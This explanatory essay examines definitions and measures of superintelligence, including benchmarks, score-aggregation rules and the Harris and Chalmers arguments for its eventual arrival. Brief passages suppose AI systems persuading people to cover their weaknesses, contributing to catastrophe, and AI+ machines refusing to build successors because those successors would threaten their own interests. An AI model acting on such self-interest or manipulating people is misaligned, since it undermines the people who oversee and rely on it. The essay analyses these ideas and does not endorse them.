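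Another result concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases flow. OpenAI's system proved that if an external force acts on a fluid, a solution can "blow up", meaning some quantity in it grows without limit in a finite time. This is a very different branch of mathematics from 3-SAT, so the ability isn't confined to logic puzzles. Genewein and colleagues mention the proof as an example of what AI can do today only at a steep computing cost, and imagine a future in which anyone could launch a similar run for a few dollars.

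An AI-assisted proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers' advantage over ordinary ones, comes with a version in Lean. A computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, so mathematicians don't have to trust the system that wrote it. Few other fields have anything similar. No program can verify that a peace treaty proposed by an AI will hold, for example, so success in mathematics is weak evidence that AI would succeed in diplomacy.

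A list of solved problems also leaves out the failures. A system that solves nearly every problem it attempts and one that solves very few could both produce ten famous proofs. Benchmarks therefore give a better idea of how reliable AI reasoning is, though the proofs show how good it can be at its best.

### Working memory

Many working memory tests require people to change information as well as remember it. Hendrycks and colleagues give the model the words "Fleep, Zorp, Glim, Chair" and ask for the nonsense words in alphabetical order, or give it the list 10, 20, 30 and ask it to add 40 and then reverse the order. In other items, the model must judge whether two short tunes are the same, or work out from a video of a kitchen whether the stove would be on its left if it faced the window. The hardest items require it to answer questions about the plot of a whole film, including questions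 that the film doesn't answer.

People can hold very little in mind at once. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller estimated the limit at about seven items, and later researchers, who took more care to stop people grouping items together, put it nearer four. The closest equivalent in a language model is its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at one time. Several leading models accept a million tokens (words and pieces of words), which is around 750,000 English words, or more than the whole of *War and Peace*.

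Machines have a real advantage in working memory, but the raw numbers exaggerate it. One item in a person's mind can contain a lot of information, as when a chess master remembers twenty pieces as four or five familiar patterns. A context window also works partly like a sheet of paper, and anyone can "remember" a hundred digits that are written in front of them. It is therefore better to compare how well people and machines use the information.

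Models have often handled long texts less well than their capacity suggests. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues showed that models of the time, now several generations old, answered questions best when the relevant passage was near the beginning or end of a long text, and often missed it in the middle. Hendrycks and colleagues treat a score of 55% on LongBench v2, a test of reading long documents, as a sign of proficiency. Human experts scored slightly lower with 15 minutes per question. Hendrycks's group judged GPT-5, but not GPT-4, proficient by this standard. They also warned that very long contexts take a lot of computation and can overload a model's ability to attend to what matters.

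In 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 37 percentage points higher on ARC-AGI-3 when its scaffold preserved and compressed its earlier reasoning. This is some evidence that much of its apparent weakness in reasoning came from a limit on how much earlier work it could retain.

In 2025, GPT-5 could process a whole novel at once and earned full marks for working memory with text, but it earned only 2 of the 8 percentage points available for sound, images and combinations of the two. Khoja and Hiscott report that it scored 59.7% on MindCube, a test of remembering where things are in a space, up from 38.8% for the earlier GPT-4o but still below the human average.

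Long-term memory is a separate ability, and a model that lacks it can easily seem to have it if its context window is large. To test for it, Hendrycks and colleagues introduce a model to several fictional people, give it 48 hours' worth of other experiences, then start a new session and ask which person is the botanist. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero because nothing they processed after training changed them.

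Users get round this by putting notes, old conversations or an entire codebase into the context window. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say that this one fails for work that needs weeks of accumulated experience. The model is like a new employee who reads a complete file on the company every morning but never gets better at the job. Khoja and Hiscott thought this was the only gap that ordinary engineering would probably not close, but they expected a single breakthrough to be enough.

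### Is a computer a million times faster?

The most dramatic claims about machine superiority concern speed. Bostrom's 2014 book compares neurons, which fire at most about 200 times per second, with a processor that completes two billion cycles per second, ten million times as many. According to Davey (2016), in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, the neuroscientist Sam Harris used a more cautious ratio in a 2016 talk, saying that electronic circuits run about a million times faster than biochemical ones. At that speed, a machine no more intelligent than a team of MIT researchers could do 20,000 years of human-level intellectual work in a week.

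The arithmetic is right. A million weeks is about 19,200 years. With Bostrom's ratio it would be ten times as many.

The speed of a system's components is not enough to tell us how fast it thinks. A neuron is slow, but the brain has about 86 billion of them working at once, and a single firing isn't equivalent to a single processor cycle. A computer's thinking speed depends on how many operations each thought needs and how many it can do at the same time. Suppose a large model needs two trillion operations to produce one word. A processor doing one operation per cycle at 2 GHz would take nearly 17 minutes, much longer than any human speaker. Real systems are fast because they spread the work over huge numbers of circuits.

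A language model that writes 100 words per second is about 40 times faster than a person speaking at 150 words per minute. More hardware helps only up to a point, because the model usually has to finish one word before it can start the next. A machine that thought a million times faster than a person would do about 20,000 years' worth of thinking in a week. Nothing rules out such a machine, but the clock speed of a processor doesn't show that it will think that fast.

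Direct tests of speed give mixed results. Hendrycks and colleagues use ten simple tasks, such as multiplying 9 by 10 by 11, copying as much text as possible in a minute, saying "hello" the moment a message arrives, and drawing circles with a mouse. A model earns 1% for each task it does at least as fast as the average well-educated adult, including any time it spends "thinking". GPT-5 passed only three, those for reading, writing and arithmetic. It was slow on tasks involving images, sound or a mouse, and Khoja and Hiscott add that it sometimes reasoned at length about questions that needed no reasoning.

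Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their ten faculties. They agree that it matters, since a self-driving car has to recognise a hazard in time to react, but they regard it as only partly cognitive. A good strategy can make a system faster, but so can a better chip or network connection, which are not mental abilities.

Even a machine with Harris's full millionfold speed advantage would have to wait for physical processes. Suppose a plant-breeding project takes two years, with 18 months for people to plan and analyse and six months for the plants to grow. At a million times human speed, the 18 months of thinking would shrink to about 47 seconds, but the project would still take six months, a quarter of the original time. Harris limited his claim to "intellectual work", and in pure mathematics extra speed would shorten the work almost in proportion. In biology or engineering, a fast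 thinker could also simulate some experiments or design better ones, but only if its models of the world were accurate enough.

### Three ways to be superintelligent

Bostrom's book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A *speed* superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together vastly outperform anything that exists today across many general fields. A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, in roughly the way people are smarter than chimpanzees.

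The second form is consistent with his earlier refusal to count companies or the scientific community, because a collective has to greatly outperform those existing organisations to qualify.

These forms are good at different things. A million people working for a week put in as many hours as one person working for 19,200 years. They could translate a library, because each of them can take a different book, but they would struggle with a long proof in which every step depends on the one before. A single fast mind would do better at the proof. Both might fail on a problem that requires an idea no human-level mind could have, just as a million chimpanzees with unlimited time wouldn't discover calculus. However, Bostrom thought that any one of the three forms could eventually develop the technology to create the other two.

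Computers are especially well suited to the collective form. Training a surgeon takes decades, and training a second takes just as long. An AI developer can copy a trained model, including everything in its memory, as soon as a computer is available to run it. Genewein and colleagues list this among the advantages of digital minds over biological ones, and expect these advantages to grow with computing power. People can also pause a digital mind, restore it from a backup, or move it to a faster or more efficient machine. A company could run 10,000 copies as tax advisers during tax season and shut them down afterward.

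Copies can also share experience much more fully than people can. When a doctor learns something from a patient, other doctors learn it from a lecture or an article that leaves out most of the detail. If 1,000 identical AI systems each treated different patients, their developer could train them on complete records from all of them. It could also calculate numerical adjustments from each system's experience, average them, and apply the result to every copy, so that each would learn from all the patients.

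Sharing has limits. Genewein and colleagues caution that a record of someone else's decisions can be insufficient for learning to make good ones, because it doesn't always show what caused what. Identical copies also tend to share blind spots. If one copy can't get past a difficult step in a proof, a thousand may get stuck there too.

Biological minds may have some advantages. Brains could in principle use less energy, since they don't have to represent everything digitally. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that people think well partly because they communicate so slowly. Speech carries a tiny fraction of what happens in a brain, so people have to compress their experience into general ideas and build detailed models of what others mean. A machine that can send and receive everything has less need for such ideas and might never form them. Training on human writing seems to give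 language models many human abstractions anyway, though Genewein and colleagues consider it unclear whether this is enough.

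## Must it win in every domain to count?

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses people at all intellectual activities, while Bostrom and most later authors require only "virtually all". The difference matters mainly because current models have uneven abilities. Under Good's definition, one weak domain disqualifies a system, however strong it is in the others. The looser definition allows some weakness, but someone has to decide how much.

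Genewein and colleagues use the looser wording, which still excludes single-domain systems such as the Go program AlphaGo. A system that beats people in most domains but loses in one is harder to classify.

### Four ways to combine the same scores

Suppose a model called Osprey is 5 times as good as the best human at science, 3 times as good at engineering and twice as good at persuasion, but only 0.8 times as good at spatial awareness. (Nobody knows exactly what "5 times as good at science" would mean, so the numbers are a simplification.) Whether Osprey is above human level overall depends on how we combine the scores:

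- The **arithmetic mean** adds the four scores and divides by four. It gives 10.8 ÷ 4 = 2.7.
- The **geometric mean** multiplies the scores and takes the fourth root. It gives the fourth root of 24, about 2.2.
- The **harmonic mean** divides four by the sum of 1/5, 1/3, 1/2 and 1/0.8. It gives about 1.75.
- The **minimum** is just the lowest score, 0.8.

Osprey is above human level by the first three rules and below it by the last. The rules also react very differently when one ability improves:

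| Rule | Osprey now | Science rises from 5 to 50 | Spatial awareness rises from 0.8 to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2.70 | 13.95 | 2.78 |
| Geometric mean | 2.21 | 3.94 | 2.40 |
| Harmonic mean | 1.75 | 1.90 | 2.06 |
| Minimum | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.10 |

With the arithmetic mean, strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another, so a machine brilliant enough at science could pass as a superintelligence while being hopeless at everything else. Requiring it to win in every domain means using the minimum instead, so its lowest score has to be above 1, and well above 1 if it must *far* exceed people.

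### Averaging over the rules

In October 2025 the computer scientist Fares Fourati proposed a way to avoid choosing one rule. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses a formula that turns into each of the rules in turn as one number, p, changes:

score(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the domain scores. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. As p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. The coherence-based measure is the average of score(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. It leaves out the minimum because a score that changes only when the weakest ability improves tracks progress poorly.

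Fourati applied the formula to the ten domain scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5 gets 58% when p is 1, 50% when p is 0.5, 16% when p is 0, and almost nothing when p is negative. Its average over the whole range of p is 24%. GPT-4 gets 27% when p is 1 and averages 7%. The GPT-5 domain scores in the previous section add up to 57%, one point less than Fourati's figure.

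The case for the stricter score is that abilities depend on one another. People reason with what they can hold in working memory, and they get better at a job only if they remember what happened yesterday. Fourati also notes that the best version of GPT-5 scored about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, since percentages on two unrelated scales can easily agree by chance.

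The drop from 58% to 24% comes mostly from GPT-5's score of zero for storing long-term memories. A zero in one domain would make the geometric and harmonic means zero too, so Fourati replaced it with a floor of a millionth of full marks. With a floor of 1% instead, GPT-5's coherence score would be about 36%. Fourati also tried raising the memory score alone to 30%. That adds only 3 points to the simple mean, but by the formula it lifts the coherence score to about 55%.

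Regrouping the domains would have nearly the same effect. Hendrycks and colleagues count storing and retrieving long-term memories as two domains. If they had averaged the two into one, GPT-5 would have had no zero, and its coherence score would have been over 50% without any change to the model. So the 24% is good evidence that GPT-5 had a severe gap, but a poor estimate of how far it was from AGI. Fourati also applied the method to 17 ordinary benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had no score near zero on these, and its coherence score was 67%, close to its simple average of 72%.

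### A pass mark for superintelligence

The coherence score measures progress towards the level of a well-educated adult, so it can't identify an ASI. A proposal from November 2025 does set a pass mark. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, sorts tasks into families and compares the machine in each family with a group of human experts working under the same conditions. The machine's margin in a family is

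margin = (machine's average quality − experts' average quality) / standard error of the difference

The standard error measures how far the difference might be off by chance. Chojecki suggests requiring a margin of at least 2 standard errors, a common threshold for statistical significance.

A statistically significant lead can be small. Suppose the experts average 0.80 on a family of 100 tasks, the machine averages 0.82, and the difference varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard error is then 0.01 and the margin is 2, so the machine passes. With only 25 tasks, the same lead would give a margin of 1 and the machine would fail. The test shows how sure we can be that the machine is better, but not how much better it is.

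The proposal also has a coverage condition, which requires the machine to reach the set margin in at least 95% of families, or 19 out of 20. That would match "virtually all", but the same condition also requires the margin in *all* families, so the stricter standard of "every" applies. Chojecki admits that this already implies 100% and keeps the 95% "as a reminder".

A good statistical reason to prefer the looser rule is that requiring a win in every domain makes each additional domain another chance to fail by bad luck. If a machine were truly better than the experts in all 20 families, by three standard errors in each, chance alone would still push its measured margin below two standard errors in about one family in six. If the errors are independent, it would pass all 20 only about 3% of the time, and at least 19 about 15% of the time. Testing on many more tasks in each family would largely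 fix this.

Chojecki adds further conditions, including one that the machine's self-improvement isn't slowing down in most families. Under that condition, a machine that outperformed every expert group at everything would not count as superintelligent if it had stopped improving, which seems strange.

### Is there a scale at all?

Some philosophers think the search for the right rule is a mistake. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that lists every type of task, weights each one, and combines the results into one number, perhaps with a penalty for severe weaknesses. One such model might put a system's intelligence at 3.56. Another, about equally plausible, would give a very different figure, and no fact about the world would make one of them the correct one. Osprey, for example, scores 2.7 or 0.8 depending on the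 rule.

Even human "general intelligence" is arguably less general than it looks. People can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and they would do poorly on a test of a dolphin's everyday tasks.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call a pattern of abilities like ours "familiar intelligence." They expect AI to have "strange intelligence" instead, with a mix of superhuman and subhuman abilities and bizarre errors even in the domains where it is strong. For example, an image classifier might mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They compare such mistakes to optical illusions, which we don't treat as proof that people are unintelligent. They think strange but superhuman systems are much more likely than one that beats people at virtually everything, because people will probably keep some advantages as long as our brains work differently from AI.

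The objection about weights is convincing against averages, but much less convincing against the strict rule. If Osprey's spatial awareness score rose to 1.1, Osprey would beat people in all four domains, and so under any set of weights. The best argument for requiring "every" domain is that nobody has to decide how much science counts relative to persuasion. Somebody still has to choose the domains, though, and a critic can always propose a fifth in which people win.

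Their prediction is also open to doubt. A different architecture is a reason to expect uneven abilities, but even the weakest of them can be above human level.

Chalmers had already given a more radical reply in 2010, when he restated the argument for superintelligence without mentioning intelligence. His version needs only two specific capacities, which he called G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that a system with more of it is proportionately better at creating systems with still more. His example is programming ability. H is a capacity people care about that tends to rise with G, such as a particular kind of reasoning. If people can build a machine with more G than they have, G should grow rapidly unless something intervenes, and H should grow with it.

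Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objections about scales don't affect this version, because it compares systems on one capacity at a time. In a commentary on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained that Chalmers hadn't specified G, the abilities linked to it or the link itself. That is a little harsh, since programming is a definite candidate for G, but he was right that the argument depends mostly on the link. Chalmers agreed that the link isn't trivial. He listed doing science, creating weapons, taking over the world, bringing about world peace and being happy as capacities that people might care about, and thought the link more plausible for science than for happiness. The restated argument may therefore predict an explosion in some abilities without covering the rest, in which case it no longer predicts ASI in the full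 sense.

### Measuring how fast a machine learns

Another paper from February 2026, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, rejects generality as a goal. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, point out that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is bad at chess compared with an ordinary computer. They argue that people seem general only because we don't notice the countless things we can't do.

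They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no single learning method is best for every possible problem. If a machine spreads limited resources over infinitely many tasks, it has almost nothing left for each one. They conclude that AI systems should specialize, with one predicting how proteins fold, for example, and a different one folding laundry.

They propose superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI) in place of AGI. Such a system can *learn* to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They measure SAI by how quickly a system picks up new skills, which a fixed test doesn't show. If Osprey could raise its spatial awareness from 0.8 to 2 in a week of practice, its weakness would hardly matter, but a weakness that no training could fix might matter a great deal.

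Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They think the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have little of each and can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. They may be right about people, but the definition of ASI only requires a machine to outperform humans, however specialised humans are.

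The theorem doesn't rule out ASI either, because the usual definitions cover only tasks that interest people, not every possible problem. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that a broad system might match a specialist if it specialises internally. A developer could also put a protein specialist and a laundry specialist behind one interface, and Genewein and colleagues would count the whole collection as one ASI. They concede that a specialised method may beat even AIXI, the ideal agent at the top of the Legg-Hutter scale, on a fixed set of benchmarks, but say that AIXI eventually wins as the set widens.

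SAI has the same problem with "every", because it still requires a machine to overtake people at *any* task they can do, though only after training. Learning speeds also have to be combined across tasks, and the result depends on which average is used. A system that learns nine skills in an hour each and a tenth in 10,000 hours has a mean learning time of about 1,000 hours and a median of one hour. Someone also has to decide which non-human tasks are useful, a decision Goldfeder and colleagues leave to others.

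### Would science, engineering and persuasion be enough?

Osprey fails the "every domain" test because it is a little worse than people at finding its way around, but it would be odd to treat it as harmless on those grounds. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, argues that not every harmful outcome requires excellence across all domains. A narrow ability can be enough if it works through a powerful interface or influences a critical decision, and several moderate abilities can be effective together. The analysis also warns that a high score for reasoning doesn't show that a system can plan reliably or carry out a plan.

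A weakness also matters less if someone else can cover it. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) shows this with a simple economic model. A programmer who scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing has a harmonic mean of only 1.8, and so does a writer with the opposite scores. Together they average 5 in each skill, so the team's harmonic mean is 5. Osprey could similarly hire people with good spatial awareness or persuade them to help. Persuasion is an especially important strength because it gives a machine access to abilities it lacks.

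Some gaps are harder to fill. In the same model, a firm's best size depends on how well its members coordinate:

best size = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

where c is their average coordination score. A score of 0.75 gives a best size of 6, and 0.95 gives 34. Above 1 there is no limit, because each additional member makes the others more productive.

Imas and colleagues use this to compare different kinds of uneven AI. If AI beats every human at the tasks themselves but coordinates only as well as an average person, AI firms still work best with about seven copies of the AI, and people who are good at coordinating earn more than human specialists. If AI instead has modest task skills but coordinates better than the threshold, one giant AI firm can take over a large enough market. Two systems that each fall short of ASI in one domain could therefore have very different effects. The numbers come from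 a deliberately simple example and aren't forecasts. Even in their ASI case, which covers only machines near the threshold, human specialists keep jobs in a small market where they are still worth their wages.

The answer depends on the purpose of the threshold. For preventing catastrophes, Osprey could matter as much as a full ASI, and waiting for a machine that wins in every domain would mean acting too late. A company could also easily evade a law with that threshold by leaving its model bad at one harmless task. A limit on named abilities, such as designing weapons or manipulating people, would be harder to evade this way, though lawmakers might leave out the ability that turns out to matter.

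Osprey doesn't meet the full definition, and that matters for questions about work and dependence. As long as people are better at something the machine needs, they can sell that service and may have some bargaining power. Once the machine is far better at everything, people can compete only on price.

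## What is the argument that it is a matter of when?

Most people who call superintelligence a matter of "when, not if" argue that the brain shows ordinary matter can be intelligent, that engineers keep improving their machines, and that human ability is unlikely to be the upper limit. They conclude that, given enough time, somebody will build a machine that surpasses human ability.

### Harris's three assumptions

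Millions of people have heard this argument from Sam Harris, in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, his TED talk from June 2016. He said that anyone who doubts that superintelligent AI is possible, let alone inevitable, must reject at least one of three assumptions:

1. Intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems.
2. People will continue to improve their intelligent machines.
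3. Humans don't stand on a peak of intelligence, or anywhere near one.

The first assumption is meant to show that a generally intelligent machine is possible. In *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?*, Harris (2015) described the brain as 1,200 cc of "salty porridge" that can learn new concepts and use them in unfamiliar situations, so he saw no reason why a sufficiently advanced computer couldn't do the same.

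The second assumption, that people will keep improving their machines, takes the argument from what could happen to what will happen. Harris expects them to continue because intelligence is so valuable. They want to cure Alzheimer's disease and cancer, and better machines would help. He adds that the speed of progress doesn't matter, because machines would still reach superintelligence, only later, even if Moore's law failed and chips no longer doubled in complexity every couple of years.

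Without the third assumption, machines might match people and then stop improving. Harris pictures a line of intelligence with a chicken at one end, ordinary people further along, and the mathematician John von Neumann beyond them. He thinks it overwhelmingly likely that the line continues far past von Neumann.

These assumptions aren't quite enough to show that superintelligent AI is inevitable, although Davey, summarising the talk, wrote that they are. Harris claims that "any progress is enough", but progress can continue forever without reaching a given point. Suppose a machine starts at 50% of human ability and gains 20 percentage points in the first decade, 10 in the second, 5 in the third, and so on. It improves every decade but never gets past 90%. The argument works only if the gains don't shrink too quickly and the progress covers virtually all cognitive domains, not only the ones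 that are easiest to automate.

The second assumption also leaves out most of the ways the work could stop. Harris imagines two outcomes. Either machines keep improving until they surpass people, or progress stops for good, which he concludes would take something that destroys civilisation as we know it, such as a nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid. But investors could also lose interest, researchers could run into a problem they can't solve, or governments could forbid the work. Harris says there is "no brake to pull", and his only support for this is that intelligence is valuable. Survival is valuable too, and he warns in the same talk that these machines could destroy us, which is a reason to look for a way to stop.

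He is more convincing when he separates inevitability from timing. He calls it a "total non sequitur" when researchers reassure the public that superintelligence is 50 or 100 years away. His argument also doesn't support the claim that superintelligence is near.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers had already published a stricter version in 2010, built on his three levels: AI (at least average human intelligence), AI+ (above the most intelligent human) and AI++ (superintelligence). His argument has one premise for each step:

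1. **Equivalence:** there will be AI, before long, absent defeaters.
2. **Extension:** if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. **Amplification:** if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.

It follows that there will be AI++ "before too long", absent defeaters. He laid out the argument this way so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was wrong.

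This worked only in part. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on the paper. In his reply, Chalmers counted about four that wholeheartedly endorsed the idea and about eleven that leaned towards it or discussed it sympathetically. About seven rejected it outright, but only three of those engaged with the premises in detail.

By "before long" Chalmers meant within centuries, and by "soon after" he meant within decades. He kept these limits deliberately loose, since many believers at the time predicted superhuman machines within decades. He thought the main obstacle was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040, but he put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at somewhat over one-half. After Ethan Mollick's favourable verdict on Claude Fable 5.2, the 2040 estimate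 already looks too cautious.

The economist Robin Hanson objected that the conclusion was too weak to matter, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually produce superintelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that these gains would be too slow to do so within the time limit in his argument. At three IQ points per decade, people would gain 90 points in 300 years. That might take them to the level of AI+, but it would not put them as far beyond today's humans as humans are beyond mice.

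### What counts as a defeater

A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Chalmers lists two kinds:

- **Situational defeaters** are unfavourable circumstances. They include disasters, such as a global war or a nanotechnology accident, and shortages of energy, money or other resources.
- **Motivational defeaters** are a lack of will or a contrary will. People might not want to build AI or AI+, or might use laws, money or military force to prevent others from building it.

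Even with such a broad exception, the argument amounts to more than a prediction that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it. One of its premises could be false without any defeater being involved. This would happen if humans were already about as intelligent as anything can be, or weren't clever enough to design anything better than themselves, because they would then lack the capacity to create superintelligence. Chalmers admits that the boundary between a defeater and a missing capacity is blurry in places. A permanent shortage of energy, for example, could count as bad circumstances or as a missing capacity.

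Defeaters can arise at any stage. Even after people had built AI+, the machines might refuse to create successors, either because they were designed that way or because they realised that successors would threaten their interests. A proponent might answer that a single AI+ with a strong desire to build something better would be enough. Chalmers accepts that this may be right if that machine comes first, but says that other AI+ systems may be able to control it if it comes later.

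He was less worried about resources. Most feedback loops in nature eventually run short of something, but he expected foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+. He thought the most likely obstacles were motivational, though he doubted that anyone could prevent the work indefinitely.

His conclusion is therefore weaker than the slogan. He argues that superintelligence will arrive within centuries unless somebody or something stops it, and he regards a decision to stop as a real possibility. Harris treats that possibility as hardly worth mentioning.

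### Reaching human level: brains and evolution

Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. The emulation argument starts from the brain:

1. The human brain is a machine, in the sense that it consists of parts that interact according to physical laws.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine. They will be able to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour.
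3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

The third step works because Chalmers judges intelligence here only by behaviour, so an emulation that solved problems as well as a person would count as intelligent even if it had no conscious experience. The first two steps are easier to dispute. Some philosophers and scientists deny that the brain is a machine, or that people could ever emulate it, and Chalmers doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled.

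*Introduction* (Awret, 2012), the opening article of the journal's symposium, summarized several commentators' objections to these steps. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield argued that the brain doesn't work by computation. Francis Heylighen thought a brain was inseparable from its surroundings, and the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky doubted that anyone could simulate its smallest physical processes closely enough.

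Chalmers replied that engineers could simulate the surroundings too, or give the machine a robot body. He expected researchers to be able to simulate individual brain cells and their changing connections very well by 2100. He allowed a second century for whatever else matters inside the cells and in the brain's overall structure, and a third for the body and its environment. These are only rough guesses, which he called "seat-of-the-pants" estimates, but a critic who relies on complexity alone has to explain why three centuries wouldn't be enough.

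The evolutionary argument is that natural processes produced human-level intelligence without planning ahead. Engineers can plan ahead, so they should be able to produce it too, and much faster.

But evolution may have been extraordinarily lucky. If intelligent life arose on only one suitable planet in a trillion, the inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them. They couldn't infer from their own existence whether the process was easy, because they could never have observed a failure. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

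Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom tried to defend the argument in their commentary. They pointed to species such as octopuses, which evolved considerable intelligence independently of our ancestors. People could have existed without intelligent octopuses, so the octopuses are evidence that at least part of the evolution of intelligence is fairly easy. Shulman and Bostrom also appealed to a contested principle, the self-indication assumption, which favours theories on which more observers exist. If intelligence evolves easily, the universe contains many more intelligent beings, so under this principle your existence is some evidence that it does.

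Chalmers was fairly sympathetic to both points but gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role. He noted that one sound argument for the premise would be enough.

Developers built today's leading systems with machine learning, not by emulating a brain or through artificial evolution. Chalmers had included machine learning among the possible routes to AI, and he doubted only one of them, writing all the code by hand. Current models are now better evidence for the equivalence premise than either of his arguments, because they already match or beat people at many of the tasks that he needed a hypothetical machine to perform.

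### Going beyond human level: extendible methods

For the extension premise, Chalmers introduces the idea of an extendible method, one that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. The argument runs as follows:

1. If there is AI, people will have produced it by an extendible method.
2. If so, they will soon be able to extend the method.
3. Extending the method will yield AI+.
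4. So, if there is AI, there will soon be AI+, absent defeaters.

Given the definition, only the first step needs defending. Some methods of producing intelligence are not extendible, including the usual one, having children. Chalmers observes that better sex doesn't produce babies who are geniuses.

Brain emulation has the same limitation, because once an emulation behaves exactly like the original, a more faithful copy will be no more intelligent. His strongest argument that machines can match people therefore gives little direct reason to think machines can surpass people. He answers that emulations would still help researchers look for something better. Researchers could run them on faster hardware, connect them in large groups, modify them, or use them to learn how thinking works.

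Machine learning makes the premise much easier to defend. Developers can improve the learning procedure or train for longer, and they have repeatedly done both. A method that improves quickly while below the best human performance, as OpenAI's models did on the ARC-AGI-3 games, might still stop improving once it gets there. But the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows that, in mathematics at least, machines can already achieve things that human experts had not.

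An opponent could reply that humans happen to be at a limit. Perhaps nothing can be more intelligent than humans, or there is no easy way to improve from here, or people can build minds as good as their own but no better. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped so close to an upper bound. He also thinks designers have more freedom than evolution, because they can sometimes see a better, very different design and move straight to it instead of making small changes to an existing one.

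The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit and that hardware breakthroughs come unpredictably. Chalmers replied that the premise requires only a small extension, from AI as good as an average person to AI better than the best person (AI+). The reply seems right, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if a method reached the first level and then failed before reaching the second.

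Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind also consider it unlikely, on engineering grounds, that AI will level off at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts large groups of AI systems working together. They expect diminishing returns, or hard limits on the growth of computing power, to determine how far AI advances.

### From AI+ to superintelligence

The amplification premise rests on I. J. Good's idea that a machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one. In Chalmers's version, the first AI+ is more intelligent than its makers by some amount, so it can create a second machine that is more intelligent than itself by at least that amount. The second can create a third, and so on.

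If each machine were 10% more intelligent than the one before, the 49th would be more than 100 times as intelligent as the people who built the first. Chalmers gives 100 times human intelligence as an example of what might count as superintelligence. He also expects the later steps to go faster than the first, because these machines would run on much faster hardware than a brain.

McDermott pointed out that a series of ever smaller gains can approach a limit. Harris's claim about progress has the same problem. Chalmers's definitions avoid it by requiring a minimum gain at every step. Whether that minimum is realistic depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

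A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks showed how much depends on this thesis by replacing machines with teachers. Suppose we train a superteacher, someone better at teaching than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train an even better one, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this to happen. Chalmers suggests that we may not be able to train a superteacher, and that the limits of the human brain may lead to diminishing returns. A machine can be redesigned in ways that a pupil can't, so the analogy doesn't refute the argument about machines, but it does show that the argument's form alone isn't enough reason to trust it.

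Chalmers wrote that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult, that optimistic predictions had repeatedly ended in disappointment, and that these failures should lower everyone's confidence. He quoted the computer scientist Alan Perlis, who said that a year in AI was "enough to make one believe in God". Chalmers had no decisive argument that AI++ is possible, and concluded only that people should take the idea very seriously.

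In the symposium, the physicist Frank Tipler argued that superintelligence is strictly inevitable. He claimed that the universe must end in a collapse, and that the laws of physics allow this only if an artificial intelligence steers it. Chalmers expected most physicists to question key parts of this argument. He added that Tipler had not shown that the steering would require superintelligence, so a machine at or below human level might be enough.

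### Bostrom's completion conjecture

Chalmers's argument is specific to AI, but superintelligence might also fall under a more general rule about technology. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture, which holds that people will eventually gain every important basic capability that any possible technology could give them, as long as scientific and technological development does not "effectively cease".

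The argument is that short-term choices affect the order of discoveries more than which discoveries are eventually made. If governments stop funding one line of research, general progress elsewhere will still make it cheaper. Eventually somebody will find an indirect route, or the direct one will become so easy that a tiny effort succeeds.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload by at least three quarters each year. If that continued, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost less than $1,000 in ten years, and a hobbyist could afford a project that only a few companies can afford now.

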